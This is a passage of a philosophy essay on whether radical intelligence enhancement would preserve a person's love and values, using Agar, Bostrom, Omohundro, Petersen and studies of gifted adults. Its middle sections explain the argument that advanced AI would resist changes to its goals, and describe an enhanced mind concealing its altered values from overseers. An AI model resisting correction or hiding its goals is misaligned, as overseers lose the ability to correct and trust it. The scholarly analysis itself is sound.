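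### Enhancement over generations

Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, looks for a slow route to radical enhancement that Agar could accept. Since Agar allows moderate enhancement, Brennan proposes that one generation enhance itself moderately, wait until its new abilities have become normal, and let the next generation do the same. Eventually people would have capacities that seem radical to us, though no individual would have changed radically. Brennan thinks Agar's arguments count against "radically enhancing effects" on a person, not against radical enhancement as such.

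There is an obvious difficulty. Every child starts life unenhanced, so after many generations, bringing a new person up to the normal level would itself be a radical enhancement. Brennan deals with this by adding three restrictions:

1. Any new enhancement must have only a moderate effect compared with the person's own baseline.
2. Doctors should measure that baseline no earlier than the age of two.
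3. Some enhancements must take place before birth or in early childhood.

He argues that very young children have only a rudimentary sense of self and do not yet value science or human achievements in the way Agar describes. People also remember almost nothing from before their third birthday, so enhancement before then could not cut them off from memories they would otherwise have had. Two-year-olds do love their parents, but a child enhanced at that age would develop her adult attachments and her new abilities together.

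A critic might say that even moderate changes can make a person feel unlike herself. Some patients who receive deep brain stimulation for conditions such as Parkinson's disease acquire new dispositions and wonder whether these are their own or come from the device. Brennan replies that these patients wanted relief from their symptoms, whereas people seeking enhancement want psychological change and can prepare for it. He draws on research on psychedelic drugs suggesting that a person's expectations, surroundings and home life affect how an experience turns out. He admits that the problem may remain and that the evidence to settle it doesn't yet exist. Preparation might also help someone accept a changed personality without addressing the worry of the woman at the clinic, which wasn't about acceptance.

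Another danger is that repeated small steps might cross an unknown threshold and produce a radical change by accident. Brennan thinks the long pauses would let scientists watch for trouble and let each generation decide whether to continue. If only a radical step were available, he says, people should not take it. These safeguards are sensible, but each generation would decide with values that earlier enhancements had helped form. Like the couple in politics, people might approve of each stage and still end up somewhere their ancestors would have wanted to avoid.

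Brennan considers this loss. Our distant descendants might be unable to relate to us or learn from our experience. He suggests that they would still be interested in their history, but then notes how little most people care about *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that died out more than a hundred thousand years ago. He thinks we might care more if our own species had evolved from it only five hundred years ago, but that our interest would still be mainly anthropological. In the end he accepts the loss for the sake of improvement, and points out that no one would have suffered it within a single life.

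It may also be impossible to say which step makes an enhancement radical, just as nobody can say which grain of sand makes a heap. Brennan answers that we can recognise clear cases, and lists four signs: the enhancement gives an ability that no unenhanced human could have, raises a serious question about moral status, significantly changes how vulnerable a person is, or leaves enhanced and unenhanced people unable to relate to each other. He treats the last sign as an indication, not a definition. This matters because if an enhancement counted as radical only when it stopped people from relating to each other, Agar's prediction that radical enhancement would damage relationships would be true by definition.

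Brennan's route concedes the most about existing adults. It avoids the loss of desires by giving new capacities to people who have not yet formed those desires, so it offers no reason to think that an adult's desires would survive. He considers an adult from a community that refused enhancement, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, who later wants to join the enhanced majority. She would need a radical enhancement to catch up. Brennan would allow it after a full medical and psychological assessment, and he compares the procedure to voluntary euthanasia because she would be risking the end of her present identity. The woman at the clinic would not qualify for this exception, because she has no enhanced majority to catch up with. On Brennan's view she should refuse, although her descendants might one day have minds as powerful as the one the clinic offers her.

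## Whether a rational mind would keep its goals

Brennan's route does not help an adult who already loves someone. She needs a different assurance, and a line of thought from David Hume to recent work on AI seems to offer one. On this view, intelligence helps people get what they want but doesn't choose it for them. If the woman at the clinic reasons well, she will also see the danger of becoming indifferent to her daughter and take steps to avoid it.

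### Intelligence as a means

Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". In *What might superintelligences value?*, a post for Oxford University Press, the philosopher Tim Mulgan explains that we should change our beliefs if they don't fit the world, but if our desires don't fit it, we can reasonably try to change the world instead. Hume's view still allows facts to affect what we want. As one of Mulgan's readers pointed out, someone who wants a glass of gin will stop wanting it on learning that the glass contains petrol. But that person loses only an instrumental desire, as when someone loses interest in Ammann's empty chocolate box.

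In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applied a similar idea to machines. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he roughly means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have far more of this skill than any human and use it only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

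Bostrom does not think the thesis depends on Hume being right. Even if believing an act to be good could by itself move someone to do it, a brilliant agent might have another desire strong enough to override the belief, or might never acquire the belief. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could be an excellent planner, and so highly intelligent in the relevant sense.

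Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less intelligent, for example, would not stay intelligent for long. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist. Anyone who denies this has to say that there is some goal that even a human society with vast resources and every incentive would be unable to pursue. That seems very unlikely, since people can pursue almost anything if the reward is large enough. But Armstrong does not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense", so his argument does not establish that one can change in an existing mind while the other stays the same.

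The woman is asking about that kind of change. If the thesis is true, a mind as powerful as the one the clinic offers could love her daughter. But an equally powerful mind could be indifferent, and she can't tell from the thesis which she would get. The closest case Bostrom considers is a digital copy of a human brain that someone then makes superintelligent. He thinks it might keep some of the original person's motives, but warns that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt them.

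### Why an agent would protect its goals

A more direct reason to expect goals to survive comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. In 2008 he argued that advanced AI systems would tend to have certain "basic drives" unless someone deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom calls one of these tendencies goal-content integrity. His treatment differs from Omohundro's in some respects, but he says that the underlying idea is the same:

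1. An agent chooses what to do by predicting the results and judging them by the goals it has now.
2. Changing its own goals is one of the things it could do.
3. If it gave up a final goal, its later self would probably stop working towards that goal, which would then be less likely to come about.
4. So by its present goals the change is usually a mistake, and the agent will resist it.

The agent doesn't need any attachment to staying the same. It resists for the same reason that it would resist having its tools stolen.

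Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a story about Gandhi. In the version retold in *Slippery Slopes and the Alien Explanation* (kgorze, 2024), someone offers Gandhi a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses it, and would refuse even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want people to die. He might be delighted with the result if he took the pill, but he has to decide while he still hates killing.

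Gandhi's reasoning is very close to Agar's about the pod people. Agar uses it to argue against radical enhancement, while defenders of goal preservation use it to argue that enhancement need not take away what we care about. The reasoning supports either conclusion, depending on which procedures are available. If some procedure would make the woman more intelligent without affecting her love, she should look for it, though Omohundro's argument cannot show that one exists. If every procedure would destroy her love, the argument gives her a reason to stay as she is.

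The same theory also gives her a reason to go ahead, because Bostrom thinks greater intelligence would help most agents achieve their goals, whatever those are. Her love for her daughter is therefore a reason for both enhancement and caution. But he notes that someone with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for her own intelligence. The woman might do best to find a medical researcher willing to undergo the procedure in her place, which would protect her love for her daughter but put the researcher's own attachments at risk.

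Omohundro's argument gives a mother only an instrumental reason to keep loving her daughter, which is that she is more likely to look after her if she loves her. But people can also have final desires about their own desires. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to be motivated by compassion. A mother who wants to go on loving her daughter, as well as to see her cared for, has a further reason to resist losing that love.

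Such desires can also lead an agent to change its goals, since someone who lacks compassion may want to acquire it. Bostrom lists three further exceptions. An agent may benefit from coming to value its promises for their own sake, because others will then trust it. Other people may care what its goals are, which can give it a reason to adopt goals that please them. And an agent may drop a goal that takes up more memory or processing than it is worth. The last exception is the most worrying for the woman. A mind that dropped goals to save resources might discard its fondness for an old friend on another continent because the fondness so rarely affected what it did.

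### Where people fall short of the argument

An agent can protect its goals only if it knows what they are, controls how they change and correctly predicts the effects of the change, and people have trouble with all three.

Bostrom thinks we often let our values drift because we don't know precisely what they are. The woman wants justice, but she may never have decided how much of that desire is to punish the guilty and how much is to protect the innocent. Her love for her daughter includes anxiety, pride, pleasure in the girl's company and a willingness to make sacrifices. An enhancement might leave some of these and remove others, and she can't ask the clinic to preserve something she has never managed to describe.

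She would have little control even if she could describe it. A programmer might be able to store a machine's goals separately from its knowledge, but human brains don't seem to be arranged like that. The systems that attach a mother to her child also help her remember, notice and decide. People's values often change as they marry, move or take up new work, without their deciding on the change or being given a chance to refuse it.

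Some changes in desire are easier to predict. In Bostrom's example, someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to love the child. She may want to become a person who cares about someone else for that person's own sake, or she may want the experience of being a parent, which includes that love. Either way, her present desires support the change, so Omohundro's argument gives her no reason to resist it. She can also ask other parents how having a child changed them. The woman at the clinic has nobody to ask, and she would have to predict the interests of a mind she could not understand. She could reason perfectly from her present desires and still lose them if she is wrong about what the procedure will do.

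### Stable goals need not be good ones

Gandhi's pacifism is an example of reflective stability. Goals are reflectively stable if the person who holds them would choose to keep them, even if he could change them and understood the change. But if Gandhi somehow became a murderer, his desire to kill might be just as stable. He would refuse a pill that restored his pacifism, because taking it would mean fewer murders.

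*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the point with an imaginary AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. The AI considers redesigning itself to feel happiness and care about it. It correctly predicts that its happy later self would never want to change back. But it also predicts that this self would spend resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes, so it leaves itself unchanged. A person who took a pill that made her care about titanium cubes above everything else would refuse to change back for the same kind of reason.

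Omohundro's argument therefore applies whatever desires a mind starts with, and it gives both a saint and a sadist a reason to stay as they are. The philosopher Allan Gibbard has suggested that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who sought to maximise suffering in the world. If so, he would turn down a pill that made him kind. The woman and her enhanced self might each refuse to become the other, and each would be reasoning correctly from her own desires, but their refusals would not show whose desires are better.

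### Whether understanding changes ends

Hume's opponents think knowledge can change what we want for its own sake. As Mulgan presents the Kantian position, some things are worth wanting and others are not, so rational beings who learnt more would change their desires and eventually want the same things. One of his readers objected that Kant's moral principle is purely formal and doesn't recommend any particular end. Many people also believe that enough intelligence would lead to moral truth. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth, who argued that consistency requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

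Mulgan describes one way that convergence could happen. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge is useful for almost any purpose. While trying to understand the universe, superintelligent beings might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value, and this might lead every rational agent to abandon its earlier inclinations. He thinks we can't rule this out until we understand the universe ourselves. But he gives no reason to think it likely, and he warns that a purpose discovered this way might have no place for human beings.

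Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them. This is convincing for a machine built from scratch to count sand, but less so for the woman, who already has as much moral understanding as other people and whose enhanced self might have more. Mulgan thinks the dispute between Hume and Kant matters most for minds that understand from the inside what it is like for a relationship to go well or badly.

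If she did discover moral truths, they might not favour her daughter. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that some philosophical arguments recommend drastic revisions to human values. These arguments typically start from the claim that evolution gave us our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not the values were correct. Parental love is an obvious target. The woman's enhanced self might conclude that her daughter matters no more than any other child. She would not necessarily love her daughter less, since biologists know why evolution favours parental love and love their children anyway, but she might feel less justified in putting her first.

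### Petersen's argument from vague goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) questions Hume's sharp division between means and ends. He begins with Bostrom's example of an AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its designers would have to decide whether staples count as paperclips, and whether a clip counts if it is only twenty nanometres long or exists only in a simulation. They could never settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was.

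It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. If an AI revises its final goal for a reason, that reason seems to reveal a deeper goal, which was its real one all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it has changed but hasn't learnt anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He answers that agents can revise their goals by seeking coherence, that is, by making all their beliefs and desires fit together without treating any of them as beyond question. He thinks coherence is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

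People seem to do this. Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good company more than money, and most readers think he has learnt something about what is worth wanting. Even if he always wanted happiness and has merely found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that deciding what it consists in is hardly different from choosing an end. The woman's desire for her daughter to flourish is vague in the same way. Her enhanced self might decide that a girl with an overwhelmingly intelligent mother would do better living with her aunt. Her present self might be horrified by that decision, even though the desire would have survived.

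Petersen then tries to argue from coherence to ethics. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who is as indifferent to future Tuesdays as Parfit's man. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be terrified and cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her present and future selves work against each other, and Petersen thinks it is almost as if she were two people. A coherent agent has to treat its future selves as partners in a common plan.

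When a program can copy itself, its future self is not sharply different from a descendant that carries on the same purpose. Petersen argues that such a program would also look back to the people who gave it its purpose and try to understand what they had wanted. It would then find no clear boundary between their goals and everyone else's. He suggests that ethical reasoning is plausibly just the search for coherence among everyone's goals. Yudkowsky's proposal about extrapolated wishes is similar.

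The first part of this argument seems stronger than the second. A daughter may learn ambition from a domineering father without any reason to serve his ambitions, and a program might understand exactly what its designers wanted without sharing their goals. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He also admits that his argument does not apply to an AI with a goal simple enough to specify in full.

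If he is right, the woman has some reassurance, because her enhanced self would regard her as a partner and give weight to what she had wanted. But a self that gave weight to everyone's goals would also notice all the other sick children. It might cure the daughter, then work on other diseases and rarely come home.

### Change without convergence

Greater intelligence might also change people's goals without leading everyone to the same ones. Suppose someone prefers Paris to Rome, Rome to Athens and Athens to Paris. A travel agent could charge her a small fee for each exchange indefinitely. A more intelligent person would be more likely to notice the circle and give up one of the preferences, but logic would not determine which one. Thinking can also help people notice similarities they had overlooked. Someone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child may come to believe that a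 child's distance from her makes no moral difference, and start giving money to strangers abroad.

Bostrom accepts that people may change their final goals to make them more consistent. He also points out that incoherent beliefs may do little harm to someone who never deals with a clever bookmaker. The woman could likewise leave some of her desires in conflict. But if people's values are as mixed up with their other thoughts as they seem to be, she is unlikely to improve all her thinking without changing any of her values. Her enhanced self's desires would then depend partly on where she started, so the stronger her love is now, the more likely it would be to survive. This seems closer to how people change than either Hume's account or Kant's.

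The supplement to If Anyone Builds It disputes the hope that certain human values are safe because any intelligent mind would need them. One example is curiosity, without which a mind might never learn anything. The supplement argues that curiosity is only one way of getting useful information, and that a mind could instead estimate how valuable a piece of information is likely to be. A machine without any sense of wonder could learn from experience that strange squawking in the bathroom is always worth investigating, and that a discoloured patch of ground is worth a look if looking takes little effort. Since it would already investigate these things, it would have no reason to make itself delight in them. The supplement compares adding that delight to taking a drug that made you delighted whenever you opened a car door.

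The supplement treats the love of novelty in the same way, much as Yudkowsky did in his essay on boredom. It applies the same reasoning to most human values, including humour, friendship and a sense of duty to one's parents. On this view, a mind that started without them would not acquire them just by becoming more intelligent.

The woman does start with them, which makes her case more hopeful. But the supplement also suggests that an AI with an urge to explore might replace it with a more efficient calculation. Whether the woman would do the same depends on the supplement's distinction between having a drive and approving of it. She approves of her curiosity and enjoys following it, so by Omohundro's argument she has a reason to keep it. A drive she had never thought about, such as an idle interest in her neighbours, would have less protection. If the procedure accidentally removed her curiosity,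 her enhanced self might see no point in restoring it.

### The debate about amplifying human intelligence

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to make people more intelligent, has considered what such people might value, though he writes mainly about whether "human intelligence amplification" would raise or lower the risk that advanced AI will kill everyone. Writing as tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he argues that it would lower the risk. He reasons that few people think making humanity less intelligent would help, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so an increase would probably help. To the objection that we need better values more than greater cleverness, he replies that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks and that "even values depend on understanding".

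That reply assumes that understanding tends to improve values. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, posted in January 2026, Benson-Tilsen lists reasons to doubt this, many of which he says he doesn't believe. The method of enhancement might directly affect people's interests or values. It would probably target IQ, because IQ is easy to measure, and so might make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

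Other people could also change what the enhanced care about. Benson-Tilsen suggests that society might be worse at teaching ethics to people so unlike anyone before them, and worse at giving them friends and useful work. Persecution might make them selfish or nihilistic, and being cleverer than everyone around them might make them overconfident. The woman could therefore keep her values through the procedure and lose some of them afterwards because of how people treated her. In a further 2026 post, *New cause area*, he still thinks amplification would help with the risk from AI, but says he isn't sure.

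Most of this discussion is about gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, which for most people would be moderate enhancements by Agar's definition. Benson-Tilsen's earlier survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, sets a higher target and compares ways of reaching it. He thinks the danger of ending up with distorted or alien values is much greater with brain emulation, which means simulating someone's brain on a computer and then improving it. The structures beneath the cortex are especially important to what people value, but they are more varied than the cortex and so harder to copy accurately. Engineers would have to fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work.

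He prefers genetic changes made before birth, which, like Brennan's proposal, would not help an adult. He thinks editing the genes in an adult's brain cells might at best add two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. If he is right, the clinic would need another method to give the woman a radically more powerful mind. The method with the fewest physical limits is also the one he considers most dangerous to her values.

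### Gandhi and the price of small steps

The woman might ask the clinic to proceed in stages so that she could stop if she noticed herself changing. Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* shows what could go wrong. This time Gandhi can earn $1 million by taking a pill that makes him only 1 per cent more murderous. "99%-Gandhi" would behave almost like the original and could do a great deal of good with the money, so refusing seems foolish.

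Suppose that further pills are available on the same terms, and that each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5 per cent more murderous. The original Gandhi takes five pills and intends to stop at 95 per cent. But 95%-Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he is comfortable with going down to 90. At 90 he is comfortable with 85, and eventually he is killing everyone he meets in the streets of Delhi. He has taken a hundred pills and earned $100 million, a bargain the original Gandhi would have refused.

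Each Gandhi in this story looks only at his own next five pills. If they could all predict what their successors would do, the slide would stop early. A Gandhi at 5 per cent or below would go to zero. One at 6 would refuse the next pill, because taking it would lead to zero, a loss of six points. Gandhis from 7 to 11 could then safely go down to 6, but one at 12 would refuse, because he too would end up six points lower. The same reasoning makes every multiple of six a stopping point. The highest below 100 is 96, so the original Gandhi would take four pills and stop. But this depends on a long series of correct predictions, and a mistake by one Gandhi could move all the stopping points above him.

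Alexander suggests a simpler solution. Gandhi can choose a point in advance, such as 95 per cent, and commit to stopping there. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that an arbitrary point can become important as a dividing line. With a fence at 95 per cent, Gandhi earns $5 million and doesn't have to predict what anyone will do at 12 per cent.

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* proposes limiting intelligence enhancement to seven standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. He thinks the most important problems may require minds that capable, and that going further would add unnecessary risk. The woman's own limit, just enough intelligence to find the cure, would be the same kind of limit.

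She might have more trouble keeping to it than Gandhi would. He is paid the same for every pill, but the LessWrong post *faq why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues that the returns to intelligence increase as intelligence rises. If so, each stage would offer her more than the one before, when she might care less about what she was risking.

### Who decides whether to go back

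Any plan to bind the woman's enhanced self would have the same weakness as Hortense's plot against her Tuesday self, because the self being bound would know every detail of it. The enhanced self would also be much cleverer than the people trying to enforce the plan. A physical limit, such as an implant that nobody can expand, would be safer than an agreement with the clinic.

She could also ask for a trial period. This would replace some of her guesses with evidence, but only if she judged the result with her old feelings restored. An enhanced self who had stopped loving her daughter might be content and see no reason to return, so it would be better for the procedure to reverse itself automatically after, say, a month. The woman could then watch recordings of how she had behaved at her daughter's bedside. A month might still be too short to reveal the slow loss of interest that Agar fears,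 and a daughter who had spent a month with an indifferent mother might not forget it.

Automatic reversal has another disadvantage. If the enhanced self still loved her daughter and was close to finding a cure, reversal would defeat the purpose of the enhancement. If she no longer loved her daughter, the doctors might have to operate on a competent adult who was pleading with them not to. Her change would be what Agar calls rationally irreversible, even if the clinic could undo it.

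The woman could instead leave the decision to someone who stayed unenhanced, such as her husband or an old friend. That person would still have ordinary human values and would remember what hers had been. But *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists detecting mistakes and lies among the things ordinary people might do badly when dealing with the enhanced. Her husband could easily see whether she visited their daughter, but he might not be able to tell whether her reasons for staying away were good. And if she had stopped caring but wanted to keep her new mind, she could hide the change by visiting every day and being charming.

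This is a reason to set the limit lower than the task alone would suggest, and to pause at each stage long enough for the people who know her to see how she has changed. An adviser can give useful warnings only while he still understands her well enough to notice when something is wrong.

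## What is known about intelligence and what people care about

If the woman asked her husband to watch her for changes, he would have little experience to draw on, because nobody has lived with a radically enhanced person. At best, he could look at people who differ naturally in intelligence and people whose minds or values have changed in more ordinary ways.

No technology available in 2026 could do what the clinic promises. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* (January 2026) describes drugs, devices and genetic changes. Healthy people already take prescription stimulants to concentrate better, and estimates of how many use cognitive enhancers range from 2 to 45.6 per cent, depending on the sample. Erler and Müller (2025) explain in *AI as IA* that devices connecting the brain to a computer are mainly for patients, and can let a paralysed person control a robotic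 arm by thought. They say devices that also stimulate the brain are still at the research stage, and they find it unclear how such devices would lead to superhuman intelligence. Much of the work they cite dates from 2021 or earlier, so the devices may have improved since. Genetic changes are further off. Nobody has shown that they can improve human cognition, which depends on many genes, and most successful experiments have been on animals. Selecting or editing embryos could not help the woman even if it worked, because she is already an adult.

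Erler and Müller also discuss tools that improve a person's decisions without changing how her mind works. A calculator gives someone the right answer to a long multiplication but does not make her better at arithmetic. They expect most AI advisers to work the same way in the near term. If such a tool could find the cure, the woman would not have to risk her love for her daughter.

### What very able people live for

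Since the 1970s, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed people in the United States who did exceptionally well on college entrance tests at about twelve or thirteen. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reported on a survey of 1,650 of them, all from the top 1 per cent in mathematical reasoning, about four decades after they took the tests. Lubinski (2023) and his co-authors then gave the same survey to two more groups of people aged about fifty, 334 who had scored in the top 0.01 per cent at twelve and 525 who had been doctoral students in leading American science and engineering programmes.

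The survey asked people what made their lives worth living and let them answer in their own words. This is close to asking about what Williams called categorical desires. Two judges sorted the answers by whether they mentioned family, work, both or something else, and agreed about 89 per cent of the time for the two newer groups. The table gives the percentage of each group who mentioned family and work.

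| Group | Men: family | Women: family | Men: work | Women: work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | 60 | 69 | 12 | 14 |
| Top 0.5 per cent | 60 | 66 | 20 | 18 |
| Top 0.01 per cent | 68 | 75 | 18 | 25 |
| Doctoral students | 65 | 74 | 21 | 23 |

People in the top 0.01 per cent of ability were slightly more likely to mention family than people in the top 1 per cent, so there is no sign here that greater intelligence weakens family ties. The difference among women could easily be chance, since the ablest group included only 71 women. People in the ablest group were also more likely to mention work. Greater ability may have given them something more to live for without making their families matter less.

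Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering for achievement, and the survey supports them. A third of the men in the top 1 per cent had doctorates, compared with half of those in the top 0.01 per cent. Among women, the figure rose from 25 to 60 per cent. The comparison is therefore informative, because the differences in ability were large enough to go with quite different careers. Family was still the most common answer to what made life worth living.

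The answers about pride are less reassuring. When asked what they were proudest of, 84 per cent of women in the top 1 per cent mentioned family, compared with 49 per cent of those in the top 0.01 per cent. Among men, the figures were 84 and 67 per cent. These gaps may exist because the two older groups answered the question in a different way, or because the researchers counted their answers differently. In those groups, the percentages for family and work add up to 120 or more, because many people's answers counted under both headings. In the two newer groups, the total never exceeds 92. Pride in work was also lower among the ablest men, which would be odd if they had simply put their careers before their families.

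The most able people also spent less time on their families than the doctoral students did. Over the previous fifteen years, men in the top 0.01 per cent reported an average of 33.6 hours a week on family and household, compared with 40.1 for the male doctoral students. Women in the two groups reported 40.6 and 52.0 hours. These differences are weak evidence of the slow loss of interest Agar predicts, though he might see them as an early sign. Someone who spends 33 hours a week on family and household is hardly indifferent to them, and the doctoral students were also extremely able, with general ability closer to the top 0.5 per cent.

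People with outstanding careers also don't seem to have worse family lives. Among 1,826 gifted people from the wider study, those with exceptionally successful careers did as well as or better than equally able people with more typical careers on measures that included well-being and family relationships.

The survey had no group of average ability, so it can't show whether very able people care about their families more or less than other people do. About 30 per cent of those in the two newer groups did not take part, and people who had lost interest in others might have been less willing to answer a long questionnaire. "Family" could also mean a spouse and children who came into someone's life long after the test at age twelve, so a person who valued family highly might not have spoken to their parents for years.

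### Marriages between people of unequal ability

Agar predicted that if only one partner enhanced, the couple would come to relate somewhat like an adult and a child. People who score in the top 0.01 per cent offer a rough test of this. They are so rare that most of their spouses must have scored lower, often much lower.

Lubinski found no significant difference in spouses' education across the four groups. Spouses had about a four-year degree on average, even in the most able group, where more than half of the members had doctorates. Yet among members of that group who reported their income, about 81 per cent of the men and 76 per cent of the women were married, almost exactly the same proportions as in the two older groups. People in all the groups also reported high satisfaction with their romantic relationships.

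These results give some support to Davies, who expected that a very intelligent person could enjoy life with a less intelligent partner. The support is not strong, because education is a poor measure of intelligence, and a husband with an ordinary degree may be as intelligent as his wife. More importantly, these couples were already unequal when they met. Each partner chose the other knowing roughly what the difference was like, and those who would have minded it presumably married someone else. The woman at the clinic would create a gap in a marriage that began without one. Still, the results make it unlikely that a large difference in ability alone would spoil a marriage.

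### Abilities and interests

The woman's curiosity may depend more on her abilities than her love does. Lubinski reports that people who are better at mathematical and spatial reasoning than at verbal reasoning tend to be drawn to science and engineering. People who are better at verbal reasoning tend to prefer other fields, even when they are far better at mathematics than the typical person with a science doctorate. What people want to do with their lives therefore depends partly on which of their abilities is strongest, as well as on how strong it is.

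This gives premise 2 some support, and suggests that a person could lose interest in one subject by becoming much better at another. Suppose the clinic made the woman twice as good at mathematics but ten times as good with words. She would be better placed than ever to settle her conjecture, but she might prefer to write novels. An enhancement that raised all her abilities in proportion might be safer for her interests than one that raised a single ability. However, this evidence comes from comparing different people, some of whom may have become good at mathematics because they already loved it. In that case, changing their ability would not necessarily change how much they love it.

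According to a news report from the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, researchers used test scores and a questionnaire about personal values to make good predictions about the fields in which nearly 700 gifted adolescents would become eminent by age fifty. If a person's values at thirteen can help predict her career nearly four decades later, at least some of them must be fairly durable. However, all these people kept roughly the abilities they had grown up with.

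The surveys also give little support to the idea that intelligent people come to want the same things. In the ablest group, women cared more on average than men about having time for close relationships and making sure that nobody goes without what they need, while men cared more about earning a high income and being successful at work. The doctoral students showed much the same pattern (the correlation was 0.69), and so do people in general. If greater understanding brings people's ends together, the effect is hard to see among people this able, though a Kantian could reply that even they do not understand enough to agree.

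Great ability doesn't make everyone want to use it all the time either. When the survey asked how many hours people would be willing to work in their ideal job, a quarter of the women in each of the two newer groups said fewer than forty hours a week, compared with fewer than a tenth of the men. This doesn't fit well with the fear that a brilliant mother would necessarily become absorbed in her research.

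The woman's religious faith may be more at risk. When the doctoral students were in their twenties, their answers showed mainly scientific interests and theoretical values, and they scored lower on religiosity. But the researchers had recruited them from science and engineering departments, so the result may reflect only the kind of person who chooses a doctorate in those fields, and it does not show that becoming more intelligent makes anyone less religious.

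### Friends and satisfaction with life

The best-known evidence that intelligent people need others less comes from *Country roads, take me home... to my friends* (Li and Kanazawa, 2016). The study used interviews with 15,197 Americans aged 18 to 28, who had taken a short vocabulary test as a measure of intelligence. Interviewers asked them to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 5 and to say how often in the past week they had spent time with friends or talked to them on the phone.

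Among people with an IQ of about 81, those who saw friends nearly every day had an average satisfaction of 4.16, compared with 4.12 for those who saw friends less than twice a week. Among people with an IQ of about 116, those who saw friends nearly every day were less satisfied, averaging 4.11 compared with 4.13. Li and Kanazawa conclude that more intelligent people are less satisfied when they socialise more often.

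Li and Kanazawa explain this with their savanna theory of happiness. Human brains evolved when people lived in bands of about 150 and needed allies to survive, so a life without frequent contact with friends still feels wrong to us. Li and Kanazawa think that general intelligence evolved to deal with new situations, and that more intelligent people therefore adapt more easily to modern life, where people can survive without friends. If they are right, a radically enhanced person might need company even less, which would make Agar's predictions about friendship more plausible.

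The effects are tiny, though. Psychologists often express a difference between two averages as a fraction of the population's spread, a measure called Cohen's d, and usually treat 0.2 as small. Here d was 0.05 for the less intelligent group and −0.03 for the more intelligent one. The paper calls the second group "extremely intelligent", but about one person in seven has an IQ above 116. The more intelligent people in the sample also saw their friends slightly more often than the others (a correlation of 0.12), which would be surprising if they were losing interest in friendship.

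The data come from a single round of interviews, so it is hard to say what caused what. Li and Kanazawa acknowledge that happier people may choose to see their friends more, but they report that the link between seeing friends and satisfaction remained after they accounted for how happy people had been in earlier interviews. That partly addresses the worry about the overall link, but it doesn't explain why the link would change with intelligence. The NZ Herald reported another explanation, that frequent socialising may interfere with the long-term goals that more intelligent people pursue. If so, a more intelligent person could be as fond of her friends as anyone else but short of time.

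A later attempt to find the same effect failed. Among 193 members of the Hungarian branch of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, those with more friends reported greater well-being (a correlation of 0.36), and adjusting for vocabulary barely changed this. The survey measured how many friends people had, not how often they met, and it had no comparison group of less intelligent people. It therefore doesn't refute the original finding, but its participants were considerably closer to extreme intelligence than those in the original study, and they still seemed to benefit from having friends.

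Even a much larger effect would have been weaker evidence for the woman than it seems, because satisfaction is a poor guide to what a person loves. Loving someone often makes life harder. The woman is probably less satisfied with her life than she was before her daughter fell ill, but she loves her daughter just as much. The same caution applies to research on how happy intelligent people are. *Are gifted adolescents more satisfied with their lives than their non-gifted peers?* reports that earlier studies of children and adolescents mostly found a negligible link between intelligence and life satisfaction, with figures such as −0.08 and 0.04. If intelligence made people stop caring about each other, they might be just as satisfied afterwards, like Agar's pod people.

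### Changes within one person

All these studies compare different people, but the woman wants to know what will happen if one person becomes more intelligent. Growing up is a somewhat hopeful comparison, since most adults still care about their parents, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. A child growing up also goes through puberty, earns her own living and perhaps falls in love, so her greater intelligence may have little to do with why she needs her parents less at thirty than she did at three. If she still loves them, that may be because they kept looking after her as she changed, and an afternoon procedure at a clinic could not reproduce those years of care.

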